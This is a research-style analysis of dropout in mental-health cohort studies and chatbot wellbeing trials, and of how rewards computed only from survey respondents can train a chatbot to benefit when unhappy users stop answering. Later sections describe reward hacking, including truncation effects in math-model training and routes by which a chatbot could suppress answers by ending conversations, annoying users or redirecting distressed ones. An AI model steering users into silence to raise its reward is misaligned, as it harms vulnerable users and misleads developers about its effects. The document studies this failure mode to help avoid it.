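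In *Mental disorders, attrition at follow‐up, and questionnaire non‐completion in epidemiologic research*, Dupuis, Strippoli and colleagues (2019) analyzed 3,728 residents of Lausanne, Switzerland, whom psychologists had interviewed about their mental health. About five and a half years later, 77% came back for a follow-up. People with a past or present anxiety disorder had 16% lower odds of dropping out, though this result only just reached statistical significance. A history of depression was about as common among those who returned (44%) as among those who didn't (43%).

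The same residents had also taken home about 30 pages of questionnaires to return by mail. After adjustment for other disorders and social background, people with a history of depression had 1.24 times the odds of not returning them, though they were as willing as others to see an interviewer who had phoned to arrange a time. An emailed survey is shorter, but it also relies on people to complete it without anyone waiting for them.

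Two Dutch studies with nearly the same design reached different answers. The second and third Netherlands Mental Health Survey and Incidence Studies, NEMESIS-2 and NEMESIS-3, each interviewed more than 6,000 adults and returned about three years later. Gkitakou, Ten Have and colleagues (2026), in *Are common mental disorders more persistent over time?*, compare the two:

| | NEMESIS-2 | NEMESIS-3 |
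|---|---|---|
| First interviews | 2007–2009 | 2019–2022 |
| Ages | 18–64 | 18–75 |
| Surviving participants interviewed again | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| Did a disorder in the year before the first interview predict dropout? | No, after adjustment for social background | Yes |

Retention was slightly lower in NEMESIS-3, but the difference seems too small to explain the change. The first interviews for NEMESIS-3 also overlapped with the pandemic, and common disorders had become more frequent by then. Czeisler and colleagues point out that the NEMESIS-2 team tried repeatedly to reach people and kept in touch between interviews, which may have prevented some participants from dropping out. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume dropout is harmless because an earlier survey found it was, even if that survey was run in the same country with the same methods.

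The NEMESIS-3 researchers adjusted for dropout by giving more weight to the remaining participants who had had a disorder at the start. This restores the proportion of people who were ill at the first interview, but it doesn't help if the ill people who dropped out recovered more slowly than those who stayed. Gkitakou and colleagues estimate that 55% of people with a disorder at the first interview had one again during the next three years. If the ill people who dropped out did recover more slowly, the true share would be higher.

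The reassuring cohort studies have the same gap. The Norwegian and Dutch researchers compared people by their mental health at first contact, and the Swiss researchers by their history up to that point, so none of them could show whether people who became ill afterward kept answering. The studies do show that a developer shouldn't assume distressed users always stop answering. Together with the therapy studies, they also suggest that a survey's design affects who keeps answering. The Dutch and Swiss researchers sent interviewers and the Norwegian researchers worked through employers, whereas therapy services often couldn't measure patients who had left treatment.

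### Leaving because things got better

In *From Efficacy to Scale*, a commentary on digital health, van Mierlo (2025) argues that dropout isn't always a failure, since some users leave once they have reached their goals. This is reasonable, but van Mierlo founded a digital health platform and doesn't say how many users leave for this reason.

*Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* (van Spijker, van Straten and Kerkhof, 2014) describes a Dutch trial that asked people why they dropped out. The trial randomly assigned 236 adults with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts to an online self-help course or a waiting list. Over six weeks, 21 people dropped out. Four said they lacked time, three had recovered, three didn't find the course useful, two were in a psychiatric hospital and one had joined another study. The other eight gave no specific reason. The people who dropped out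 had been more hopeless at the start, averaging 17.0 on a 20-point scale, compared with 14.2 for everyone else.

Recovery accounts for three of the 13 known reasons, too few to generalize from. The trial also excluded people with severe depression and phoned anyone whose scores became alarming, so it probably lost fewer people in crisis than a consumer product would. Even so, the average of the remaining scores left out some of the best outcomes and some of the worst.

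Of the 571 patients in Doncaster's records who came only once, 44% agreed with the service that they needed no more treatment there, 22% turned down further sessions, and 34% stopped responding. An agreed ending doesn't imply recovery, because the service referred many of these patients elsewhere, for instance to debt counseling.

In routine care, Karin and colleagues estimated that depression scores fell by 29% among patients who completed one online lesson and by 49% among those who completed all five. If most early leavers had recovered, the patients who did the fewest lessons should have improved the most, though the 29% figure again depends on the few early leavers who answered. But the 55 people who came back in the 2018 trials had an average depression score of 8.1, below the usual cutoff of 10 for moderate depression, so a good number of them must have been doing fairly well.

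In the American pandemic surveys, people whose symptoms had cleared up were no more likely to stop answering. But those surveys offered no treatment, so getting better gave nobody a reason to leave. Chatbot users do have a reason to leave once their problem is solved, so the survey results don't rule out recovery as a cause of dropout among them.

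## Attrition in studies of chatbots and wellbeing

Studies that followed chatbot users over time retained between 37% and 95% of them. All of these studies paid their participants, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary users would answer a follow-up survey. They are more useful for learning whether dropout depended on which chatbot a participant talked to or how they felt beforehand, though the studies disagree on this.

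### How many people stayed

In the trial with the best retention, participants had only one conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of the participants answered a second survey, for which the researchers raised the pay from £12 an hour to £18.

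Other trials asked people to come back day after day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Each person got one of five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). In Hong Kong, Tong, Wong and colleagues compared a waiting list with scripted chatbots that teach skills such as managing stress (*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 2025).

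Two studies lost most of their participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them responded again about a year later.

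| Study | Started | Last survey | Payment | Retained | Loss by arm | Treatment of missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 2–3 weeks | £12 an hour, then £18 | 95% | No difference detected | Used the 2,190 who returned |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily use | 2,028 | 4 weeks | £12 an hour plus bonuses | 90% | No difference detected | Compared final scores, adjusted for initial ones |
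| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | $110 plus weekly bonuses | 85% | Chatbot 13%, word games 17% | Used finishers only |
| Tong and colleagues | 285 | 3 weeks | About $6.50 per questionnaire | 82% | Chatbot 27%, waiting list 9% | Modeled all available answers |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 4 weeks | $100 for finishing | 39%, after exclusions | Not given in the main text | Used finishers only |
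| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | About 12 months | $4, then $10 | 37% | No arms | Heckman correction |

### Unequal losses in the Hong Kong trial

The trial by Tong and colleagues shows most clearly how dropout can affect a chatbot's measured results. The 140 people in the chatbot group received one lesson of 10 to 15 minutes a day for ten days, and could revisit the lessons they had finished for another week. The 145 people on the waiting list got nothing until the study was over. Both groups filled in questionnaires at the start, on day 11 and on day 21. (The paper calls the last of these a one-month follow-up.)

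By day 11, the chatbot group had lost 22 people and the waiting-list group 13. By day 21, the chatbot group had lost 38, while the waiting-list group was still missing 13. Overall attrition was 17.9%, and the gap between the groups was 18 percentage points. At that level of overall attrition, even the optimistic boundary of the What Works Clearinghouse allows a gap of only about 10 points.

The people who dropped out had also been more depressed and anxious at the start. Those missing on day 21 had an average initial PHQ-9 depression score of 9.57, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. On the GAD-7 anxiety scale, the averages were 11.22 and 7.33. Tong and colleagues report these figures for the two study groups combined, so they don't show whether the chatbots made distressed people in particular more likely to leave.

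Still, their results allow a rough check on how much the losses mattered. They publish both the plain average of the day-21 answers, which is what a developer would get by averaging its survey responses, and estimates from a statistical model that uses the earlier answers of people who later left.

| Score on day 21 (lower is better) | Chatbot | Waiting list | Chatbot minus waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
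| Depression, plain average | 6.85 | 7.14 | −0.29 |
| Depression, model estimate | 7.28 | 7.33 | −0.05 |
| Anxiety, plain average | 6.40 | 6.73 | −0.33 |
| Anxiety, model estimate | 7.03 | 6.87 | +0.16 |

In the plain averages, the chatbot group looks slightly better off on both scales. In the model's estimates, its advantage on depression nearly disappears and its advantage on anxiety becomes a small disadvantage. The table shows that unequal dropout can shift a comparison by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is as large as the apparent benefit. None of the modeled differences is distinguishable from zero, so they don't show that the chatbots failed.

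The effect on the chatbot group's own progress is larger. Its average depression score was 7.80 at the start and 6.85 among those who answered on day 21, an apparent improvement of 0.95 points. The model's estimate of the improvement is 0.50, which could be due to chance. Even that may be too high, because the model assumes that people who left went on to fare like people with similar earlier scores who stayed. If someone felt worse after day 11 and left for that reason, the estimate would not reflect the decline.

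Nobody knows why the 38 people left, because Tong and colleagues didn't run an exit survey, which they regret. Some features of the study design could explain the losses without any harm from the chatbots. Only the chatbot group had a daily task. People on the waiting list also had a reason to stay, because they would get the chatbots at the end, whereas the chatbot group had already had its lessons by then. Of the 38 losses, 16 came after the daily lessons had finished.

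Reminders didn't clearly reduce attrition. Because of a coding error, the first batch of participants received none, while the second received daily emails about the questionnaires, with a link to that day's lesson for the chatbot group. People who got the emails completed an average of 7.9 of the ten lessons, versus 5.1 for those who didn't, but the emails had no statistically significant effect on attrition. Notifications could similarly increase use of a developer's chatbot without bringing in many more survey answers.

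### Trials with similar losses in each arm

Dropout was more even across groups when every group had something to do. Of the 28 people who left Guingrich and Graziano's study, 12 had been chatting with Replika and 16 had been playing word games, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Luettgau and colleagues detected no difference in dropout between their nine conditions, and Kirk and colleagues found none between theirs.

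These trials resemble a developer's comparison of two models more closely than the Hong Kong trial does, because most or all of their participants talked to a chatbot. Their results are reassuring about the comparisons they made. Even when dropout is equal, different kinds of people can still leave each arm, as in the example of the mathematics program, but this distorts an average less when only 5% or 10% of people leave.

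Even when few participants drop out, attrition can distort an estimate of rare harm much more than it distorts an average wellbeing reward. In the advice trial, about 6–8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on a short depression or anxiety scale between the first survey and the last. The trial lost 112 people, or about 5%. If 7% of those who returned had got worse, and half of the missing people had too, the true rate would be about 9%. The average wellbeing score would barely change, but the number of people who got worse would be more than a third higher than the number the researchers saw.

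### When the rules remove people

In several of these studies, participants could drop out of the data without choosing to leave. Guingrich and Graziano warned people that they might not be allowed to continue if they did their daily task on fewer than four days in a week. They also paid a bonus of $5 to $10 for each week with at least five days of activity. Participants who finished the study averaged 6.6 days a week. Someone who lost interest in Replika had to keep chatting or risk removal, so continued measurement depended on continued use, much as it does with a survey inside an app.

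The pair analyzed only the 155 finishers, as they had planned. Four weeks later, they invited only those finishers to another survey, and 133 responded. The response rate was 86% of the finishers, but 73% of the 183 people who began the study. A developer who surveys its current users every month can make the same mistake if it calculates each month's response rate using only the people who were still there the month before.

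*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalized chatbots, applied a stricter rule and excluded anyone who missed a session. Participants had relationship-advice conversations on five consecutive days, for $20 an hour and a $4 bonus at the end. The study reports 992 participants and 4,960 conversations, exactly five each, so 992 is the number of people who completed every session and is not a retention rate. Someone who found the first conversation upsetting and skipped the second would not be counted. Before the conversations began, the researchers had also turned away 82 people whose answers to an intake questionnaire were too sparse or too uniform to personalize a chatbot with.

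Exclusions probably account for part of the loss in the MIT and OpenAI trial as well. Fang and colleagues removed people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, or took more than 72 hours to return a required survey. They also removed people who used text when assigned to voice, or the reverse. The main text doesn't give separate counts for how many of the 1,558 missing people quit and how many were removed, so it would be wrong to say that 61% of participants dropped out.

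The study required a minimum level of use, but how much people used the chatbot depended on which version they were assigned. Even among people who finished the study, those assigned to text spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with it, compared with 6.2 minutes for those assigned to an expressive voice. The requirement could therefore remove different kinds of people from each arm, even though the researchers had assigned people at random.

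The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. This finding covers only people who kept using it for four weeks, so the analysis leaves out anyone who felt lonelier after ten days and dropped out. The trial surveyed people every week, so it may have recent loneliness scores for many of those who left. Comparing those scores with the finishers' would be a useful check, similar to the one the English therapy services could make in Newham.

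### Who left the Character.AI survey

In Hong Kong, more distressed participants were more likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse among Character.AI users. A person whose initial wellbeing was one standard deviation higher had about 27% lower odds of completing the second survey, after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and several measures of chatbot use. People who made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives were also less likely to complete it, with about 37% lower odds per standard deviation.

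Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website. The best predictor of returning for the second survey was the number of tasks a person had previously completed there, not anything related to mood or chatbots. An increase of one standard deviation in that number roughly doubled the odds of returning. By the time of the second survey, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, and the researchers had no other way to contact them. Of the remaining 478 or so, 439 (92%) answered.

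Nearly all the attrition in this study therefore happened because people left the website that delivered the survey. Few of those who could still receive it ignored it. A developer who surveys users only inside its app faces the same problem, except that its users' reasons for leaving are more likely to involve the chatbot. The distinction between leaving the website and ignoring the survey may also explain why the Hong Kong and Character.AI results differ. The Hong Kong trial lost people within three weeks, during or soon after a ten-day course about mental health. The Character.AI study lost people who gave up a source of small earnings over a year, and happier people may do that sooner, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

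To allow for these losses, they used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the outcome for that selection. They acknowledge that it can't remove all bias from causes they didn't record. Their main conclusion is that people who stayed heavily engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing, largely because they spent less time with other people. This conclusion depends partly on the correction.

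Like the cohort studies of the general public, both studies compare people by their initial scores, so neither can show how those who left were doing afterward.

### Reviews of earlier trials

Larger collections of trials suggest that the Hong Kong result was not due to chance, though its gap between groups is unusually wide. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomized trials. On average, 22% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. The figure was 18% in trials lasting up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. In the longer trials, the odds of dropping out were 1.33 times as high in the chatbot groups as in the control groups. In the shorter trials, they were 1.22 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

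Jabir and colleagues also found that attrition tended to be higher when the comparison was a waiting list, which fits the contrast between the Hong Kong trial and Guingrich and Graziano's. But they searched for trials in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so their average comes mostly from scripted programs. People might abandon a scripted lesson out of boredom but stop using a modern companion chatbot for different reasons.

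Researchers have rarely checked how much such losses could change their conclusions. *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research* (Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson, 2021) reviewed 36 randomized trials of health programs delivered by phone or similar devices. None had tested how its results would change if the missing answers depended on the unseen outcomes. The more recent chatbot studies have done little to address this. The model used in Hong Kong assumes that earlier answers account for the missingness, and the studies that analyze only finishers don't adjust for it at all. The Heckman correction allows for unseen causes of missingness, but it relies on assumptions of its own.

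### Paid panels and product users

A developer can't expect its users to match the 95% survey response rate that Luettgau and colleagues achieved. Their participants had signed up to a website to take paid surveys, agreed to a two-part study and earned 50% more for the second part. Retention also tends to fall when a program moves from research into ordinary use. In the online therapy that Karin and colleagues studied, the share of people missing at the end was about twice as high in routine care as in the trials.

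Payment probably changes who answers as well as how many do. Paid participants have a reason to answer whether or not the chatbot helped them. Unpaid users are more likely to answer for reasons that depend on the chatbot, such as gratitude, anger, or still having the app open. The link between wellbeing and answering could therefore be much stronger among product users than in any of these studies. It could also run in either direction, since angry users may answer to complain. None of the studies measured the link in people who weren't paid.

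The experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows how paying participants can keep their reaction to a chatbot from affecting dropout. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet those who got a colder version were no more likely to drop out over the next four weeks. In a commercial product, where people can switch to another chatbot, the colder versions would presumably have lost more users. The equal dropout rates make the trial's comparison of wellbeing more trustworthy, but developers can't use them to predict how many users would leave after release.

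Payment also keeps people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. This helps researchers measure a model's effect over a fixed period, because they can include the outcomes of people who disliked it. But the result may differ from the model's effect in everyday use. If a chatbot gradually makes people feel worse, a paid participant may continue for the full month, while an ordinary user might quit in the first week and come to less harm. Another user who becomes attached to a companion chatbot might use it for hours a day, far more than the ten minutes most of these studies required.

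Panels can reach people who have stopped using a product, which is a clear advantage over surveys inside the product. Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, 108 (a quarter) had stopped using chatbots. An in-app survey would have missed them, but Prolific could still send them the questionnaire and pay them to answer it.

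## What a model is trained to do when only answers count

Training shifts a model toward whatever raises its reward. If the reward is the average score among users who answered a follow-up survey, it rises when a change in the model makes unhappy users happier, but also when the change makes them stop answering. How strongly training favors nonresponse depends on choices that can look like routine data cleaning, such as whether the developer skips blank scores or fills them in.

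### How silence raises the average

Divide the users into groups. Each group makes up a share w of all users, answers the survey with probability p and has an average score of r. The respondent mean, J, is

J = Σ w p r / Σ w p

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The quotient rule from calculus gives the effect on J of a small change in one group's response probability:

∂J/∂p = (w r × Σ w p − w × Σ w p r) / (Σ w p)² = w (r − J) / Σ w p

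Whether more answers from a group raise or lower the current average, J, depends only on the sign of r − J, where r is the group's score. If the group scores below J, J rises when fewer of its members answer. Even a user who feels fairly well can lower J by answering, for example by scoring 60 when J is 65.

In the running example, 700 of Model B's users score 70 and answer 60% of the time, while 300 score 30 and answer 20% of the time, so J is 65.0. If the response rate of the badly-off users falls to 10%, J becomes

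(0.7 × 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 30) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 67.3

Nobody is better off, and the true mean is still 58. J rose only because 30 people stopped answering. To raise J as much through better advice, at the original response rates, the developer would have to move about 124 of the 300 badly-off users from 30 to 70.

J is a poor objective even if the model has no influence over who answers. Raising a group's score by one point raises J by w p / Σ w p, the group's share of the answers. Model B's badly-off users are 30% of its users but only 12.5% of its respondents. If all of them improved by 10 points, the true mean would rise by 3 points and J by 1.25. Training on J therefore undervalues help for people who rarely answer.

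### How the baseline changes the objective

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters to make high-scoring conversations more likely. For each conversation, these methods compute the adjustment that would make it more likely, written ∇log π, where π is the policy. They multiply this adjustment by the conversation's score and average the results over many conversations.

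Most developers first subtract a baseline, b, which is often the average reward. Training then makes better-than-average conversations more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. With complete data, the update is the average of

(R − b) × ∇log π

and the choice of b makes no difference to the objective. The probabilities of all possible conversations must add up to one, so they can't all rise together, and the average of ∇log π is zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward just makes training less noisy.

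That stops being true when the developer skips conversations without a survey answer. With O equal to 1 for an answer and 0 for silence, the update becomes the average of

O × (R − b) × ∇log π

For a fixed b, this is the gradient of E[O × (R − b)], which differs only by a constant from

E[O × R + (1 − O) × b]

Skipping silent users while subtracting b therefore trains the model exactly as if every silent user had scored b. If b is the average observed reward, J, the update points in the same direction as the gradient of J, because the quotient rule gives

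∇J = E[O × (R − J) × ∇log π] / P(O=1)

When a conversation leaves a Model B user badly off, it contributes 30 − 65 = −35 to the update if the user answers and 0 if not. With a 20% chance of an answer, the average contribution is −7. If another conversation leaves the user just as badly off but with only a 10% chance of answering, the average is −3.5, so training favors that conversation. With a baseline of 0 instead of 65, the averages would be +6 and +3, and training would favor the conversation that brings in more answers.

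The closest experiment involved math problems instead of surveys. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per response. About 40% of responses initially ran past the limit and were cut off before the final answer, so nobody could tell whether they would have been right. The researchers compared three ways of handling these responses:

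| Treatment of cut-off responses | Accuracy of finished responses | Accuracy of all responses, counting cut-offs as wrong | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | Fell sharply at first | Rose | Fell |
| Skip them, and subtract the average of finished responses | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Skip them, and subtract the average of all responses, with cut-offs as 0 | Fell sharply at first | Rose | In between |

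Skipping the cut-off responses and averaging over the rest is the same procedure as skipping silent users and subtracting J. With this procedure, the accuracy measured during training rose while more and more responses went unscored. The researchers regarded this as a form of reward hacking, raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. When they raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, so that few responses were cut off, the model trained this way was no more accurate than the others. They suggest it may have failed to improve because it had fewer scored responses to learn from.

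The formula also explains the intermediate result, because averaging over all responses, counting missing ones as 0, gives a baseline between 0 and J. For Model B this baseline would be 31.2, so an answer of 30 would count against a conversation by 1.2 points, compared with 35 if the baseline were the respondent mean.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, saw a related pattern in coding models. To encourage longer responses, they removed responses that were cut off at the length limit from the update but kept them in the average. Responses grew toward the limit, and performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was more stable when they removed only a random portion of the cut-off responses that weren't repetitive or already wrong.

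Both experiments show that how missing scores are handled can change what a model learns. This would probably happen more slowly with a survey than in the experiments, because a model directly controls the length of its responses but can only influence whether a user answers a questionnaire weeks later.

### What each rule for silence rewards

Whenever a rule fills in a score for a user who doesn't answer, training favors silence if that score is higher than the one the user would have given, and favors an answer if it is lower. The table shows the results of four rules for Model B, before and after the response rate of its badly-off users falls from 20% to 10%. The true mean is 58 in both cases.

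| Rule | Score given to silence | Average before | Average after | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, and subtract the respondent mean | The respondent mean | 65.0 | 67.3 | Silence from below-average users |
| Score as zero | 0 | 31.2 | 30.3 | Getting answers |
| Carry the last score forward | 50, from sign-up | 57.2 | 57.8 | Silence from users who got worse |
| Fixed penalty | −20 | 20.8 | 19.3 | Getting answers, even more strongly |

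Scoring silence as zero makes the objective equal to the response rate times the respondents' mean score. The developer can raise it by helping people or by collecting more answers, and collecting answers may be easier. Persuading one silent user who already fares well to answer adds 70 points to the total. Helping one badly-off Model B user to fare well adds an average of 36, because that user's expected contribution rises from 6 (a 20% chance of answering with a score of 30) to 42 (a 60% chance of answering with a score of 70).

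Meta's training on heart reactions is an example of this rule. Because Han and colleagues counted a message without a heart as a 0, the training could optimize only the chance of a reaction. Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also sometimes penalized the chatbot for properly refusing a request, because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal.

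The effect of scoring a missing survey as zero depends on the scale. On a reversed PHQ-9, rewards run from −27 to 0, so zero is the best possible reward, and training would favor not answering for anyone with even one symptom.

Carrying a user's last score forward hides any later change. If everyone scored 50 at sign-up, a user who has since fallen to 30 but doesn't answer is still counted as 50, which adds 20 points to the total, while a silent user who has risen to 70 is counted 20 points too low. Under this rule Model A averages 57.6 and Model B 57.2, so the developer would pick the right model, but its lead would be 0.4 points instead of 4. If B's badly-off users answered half as often, B would average 57.8 and the developer would pick it instead. With weekly surveys, the rule would also favor a chatbot that makes people feel better for a week and worse afterward, if they stop answering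 before the decline shows.

A fixed penalty treats every silence as a bad outcome, so a user who solved a problem and left would be penalized as much as one who left in despair. With a penalty of −20, persuading a silent, badly-off user to answer adds 50 points without making them any better off, while helping a badly-off user to fare well adds an average of 44. The developer would have reason to send more reminders and, if the survey appeared only in the app, to keep people using it. These effects of penalties and carried-forward scores follow from arithmetic, and the experiments with chatbots and math models didn't test either rule.

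Assigning every silent user the same score doesn't remove the problem, even if that score makes the measured average correct. Model B's 520 silent users include 280 who score 70 and 240 who score 30, for an average of 51.5. If the developer knew this and gave every silent user 51.5, the overall average would be correct at 58. But a user who scores 30 would still count for 21.5 points more by not answering, so a method that measures the current model accurately can still push training in the wrong direction.

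### Scoring every conversation with a reward model

A developer can do better by giving different conversations different scores. To do this, the developer fits a reward model to the answers received, then uses it to score everyone's conversations, including those of users who didn't answer. For a conversation with recorded features X, the reward model estimates E[R | X, O=1], the average score from people who had similar conversations and answered.

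Recommendation systems already have methods for reconstructing missing satisfaction scores from users' behavior. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) mentions two, Imputation Network and SAQRec. The paper also cautions that most existing approaches to predicting satisfaction depend on behavioral proxies, strong causal assumptions or training on past data.

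Suppose that half of Model B's users asked for practical advice and half talked about loneliness, and that the lonely users were much less likely to answer:

| | Practical advice | Loneliness | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users faring well / badly | 450 / 50 | 250 / 250 | 700 / 300 |
| Answers from those faring well / badly | 360 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 420 / 60 |
| True mean | 66.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Respondent mean | 67.9 | 54.0 | 65.0 |
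| Average of reward model scores for everyone | 67.9 | 54.0 | 60.9 |

The respondent mean is 7.0 points too high, partly because four-fifths of the answers come from people who wanted practical advice. The reward model scores all 500 conversations about loneliness, so the two subjects count equally again and the error shrinks to 2.9 points. The remaining error comes from selection within each subject. Among lonely users, 24% of those faring well answered, compared with 16% of those faring badly, and the reward model cannot learn this difference from the answers.

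Within a subject, the derivative of J still applies. Suppose a new style of reply halves the number of answers from badly-off lonely users, from 40 to 20, without helping anyone. The respondent mean for conversations about loneliness rises from 54.0 to 60.0, and a reward model fitted to the new answers would give those conversations higher scores. But while the reward model stays fixed, discouraging users from answering during training doesn't increase the reward, because the scores no longer come from the survey. The incentive returns when the developer collects new answers and refits the reward model.

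Checking the reward model against new answers won't reveal this error. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, which is good evidence that the model predicted hearts. A follow-up reward model could predict respondents' scores just as well and still overestimate everyone else's.

### Bandits with missing outcomes

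Researchers have studied missing rewards more formally in a simpler problem called the multi-armed bandit. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice. It must balance exploration (trying arms with little data) against exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best so far). A developer could use a bandit algorithm to send more and more users to the better of two models as survey scores arrive.

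In *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated clinical trials with two treatments, in which each patient's treatment either succeeded or failed. Up to half of the outcomes in a treatment were missing, and the algorithms used only the observed ones. The researchers assumed that missingness was unrelated to the outcome within each treatment, so the observed outcomes were, on average, no more favorable than the missing ones. Ignoring the missing outcomes still changed which treatment patients received.

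In one simulation, two treatments each worked for 90% of patients, but half the outcomes of one treatment were missing. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the treatment with the best current estimate, gave about 63% of the 200 patients the treatment with complete data. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, gave that treatment to only about 34%. Missing outcomes keep the uncertainty about a treatment high, so UCB keeps returning to it. The greedy algorithm tends to settle early on the treatment whose successes are all recorded.

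The same behavior can harm patients when one treatment is better. With success rates of 80% and 90%, the greedy algorithm gave about 60% of patients the better treatment when the data were complete, but less than half when many of the better treatment's outcomes were missing. With success rates of 10% and 20%, missing outcomes for the worse treatment reduced the share of patients UCB assigned to the better one to about half. Missing outcomes only slightly affected Thompson sampling, which chooses each treatment at random according to how likely it is to be the best.

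Chen and colleagues also tried replacing each missing outcome with a random success or failure, drawn at the treatment's observed success rate. This largely fixed the allocation for the algorithms that explore most, but not for the greedier ones. Those algorithms often abandon a treatment after an unlucky start, so its observed success rate tends to be too low, and filling in more outcomes at that rate reinforces the mistake.

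In *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) derive mathematical guarantees under different assumptions. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. A good algorithm chooses worse arms less often as it learns, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of choices. If regret grows in proportion to the number of choices, the algorithm keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

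When rewards are missing completely at random, an ordinary UCB algorithm can ignore the missing ones. If γ is the share of rewards observed, the upper bound on its regret grows by a factor of √(1/γ), which is an increase of about 41% when half the rewards are missing.

When missingness depends on recorded information, ignoring that information can make learning impossible. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove this by constructing two arms that produce identical data. A version with users of two chatbots would look like this:

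| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Share faring well | 90% | 10% |
| Response rate of those faring well | 10% | 90% |
| Response rate of those faring badly | 90% | 10% |
| Answers from those faring well, as a share of all users | 9% | 9% |
| Answers from those faring badly, as a share of all users | 9% | 9% |

Model C is far better, but both models have an 18% response rate and equal numbers of good and bad answers, so no amount of survey data alone could tell them apart. If the developer had also recorded something about each conversation that explained who answered, such as whether the user had settled on a plan, it could average the scores within each type of conversation and weight each type by its share of all users. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that a UCB algorithm based on such averages can find the best arm, with regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of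 choices. The method requires that the recorded information fully explain the link between answering and wellbeing, and that some people answer in every type of conversation.

*A Framework of Decision-relevant observability* (Bleile, 2025) gives a similar result for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action. Q-learning can still converge on the right values if the developer divides each observed reward by its probability of being observed. Among other conditions, that probability must not depend on the unseen reward.

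Another approach is to fill in missing rewards from similar cases, much as a reward model does. Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni (2020), in *Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards*, grouped similar cases and gave each missing reward the average of its group. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 75% of rewards missing, this raised accuracy from 78.6% to 89.6%. On a dataset of forest types, where the groups described the cases poorly, accuracy fell from 88.0% to at most 83.7%. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that errors in the filled-in rewards average zero. This assumption fails if unhappy users are less likely to answer than happy users with similar conversations.

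Mahrooghi and colleagues also cover the case in which answering depends directly on the unseen outcome. Their method needs a recorded variable that is related to the outcome but unrelated to whether the person answers once the outcome and the arm are known. The variable must also carry enough information to tell every possible outcome apart, so five levels of wellbeing would require at least five values. Under these conditions, regret again grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, but the upper limit on regret rises steeply when people with some outcomes rarely answer. The algorithm handles only outcomes with a limited number of levels, so a developer would first have to sort scores from 0 to 100 into a few broad bands.

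## Whether a trained policy could gain from users' silence

A model's average score among respondents rises whenever users who would have scored below that average stop answering. A real chatbot could come to benefit from this in three ways.

In accidental selection, a developer compares finished models and releases one whose unhappy users happen not to answer the survey. Model B beat Model A this way, although neither had learned anything about the survey. In learned avoidance, training makes replies less likely if they tend to precede bad scores, but not if they tend to precede silence. The model gradually picks up habits that keep unhappy users from answering, even though it has no information that a survey exists. In deliberate avoidance, the model uses information or a guess about how the developer calculates its reward to pick replies that influence who answers.

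In all three, the model's behavior has to affect who answers. A chatbot could have this effect by ending conversations early, by annoying people until they delete the app, or by sending a distressed user elsewhere before an in-app survey appears. The other requirements differ:

| | Accidental selection | Learned avoidance | Deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward based on respondents | Needed when the developer compares models | Needed during training, or when refitting a reward model | The model only has to believe it |
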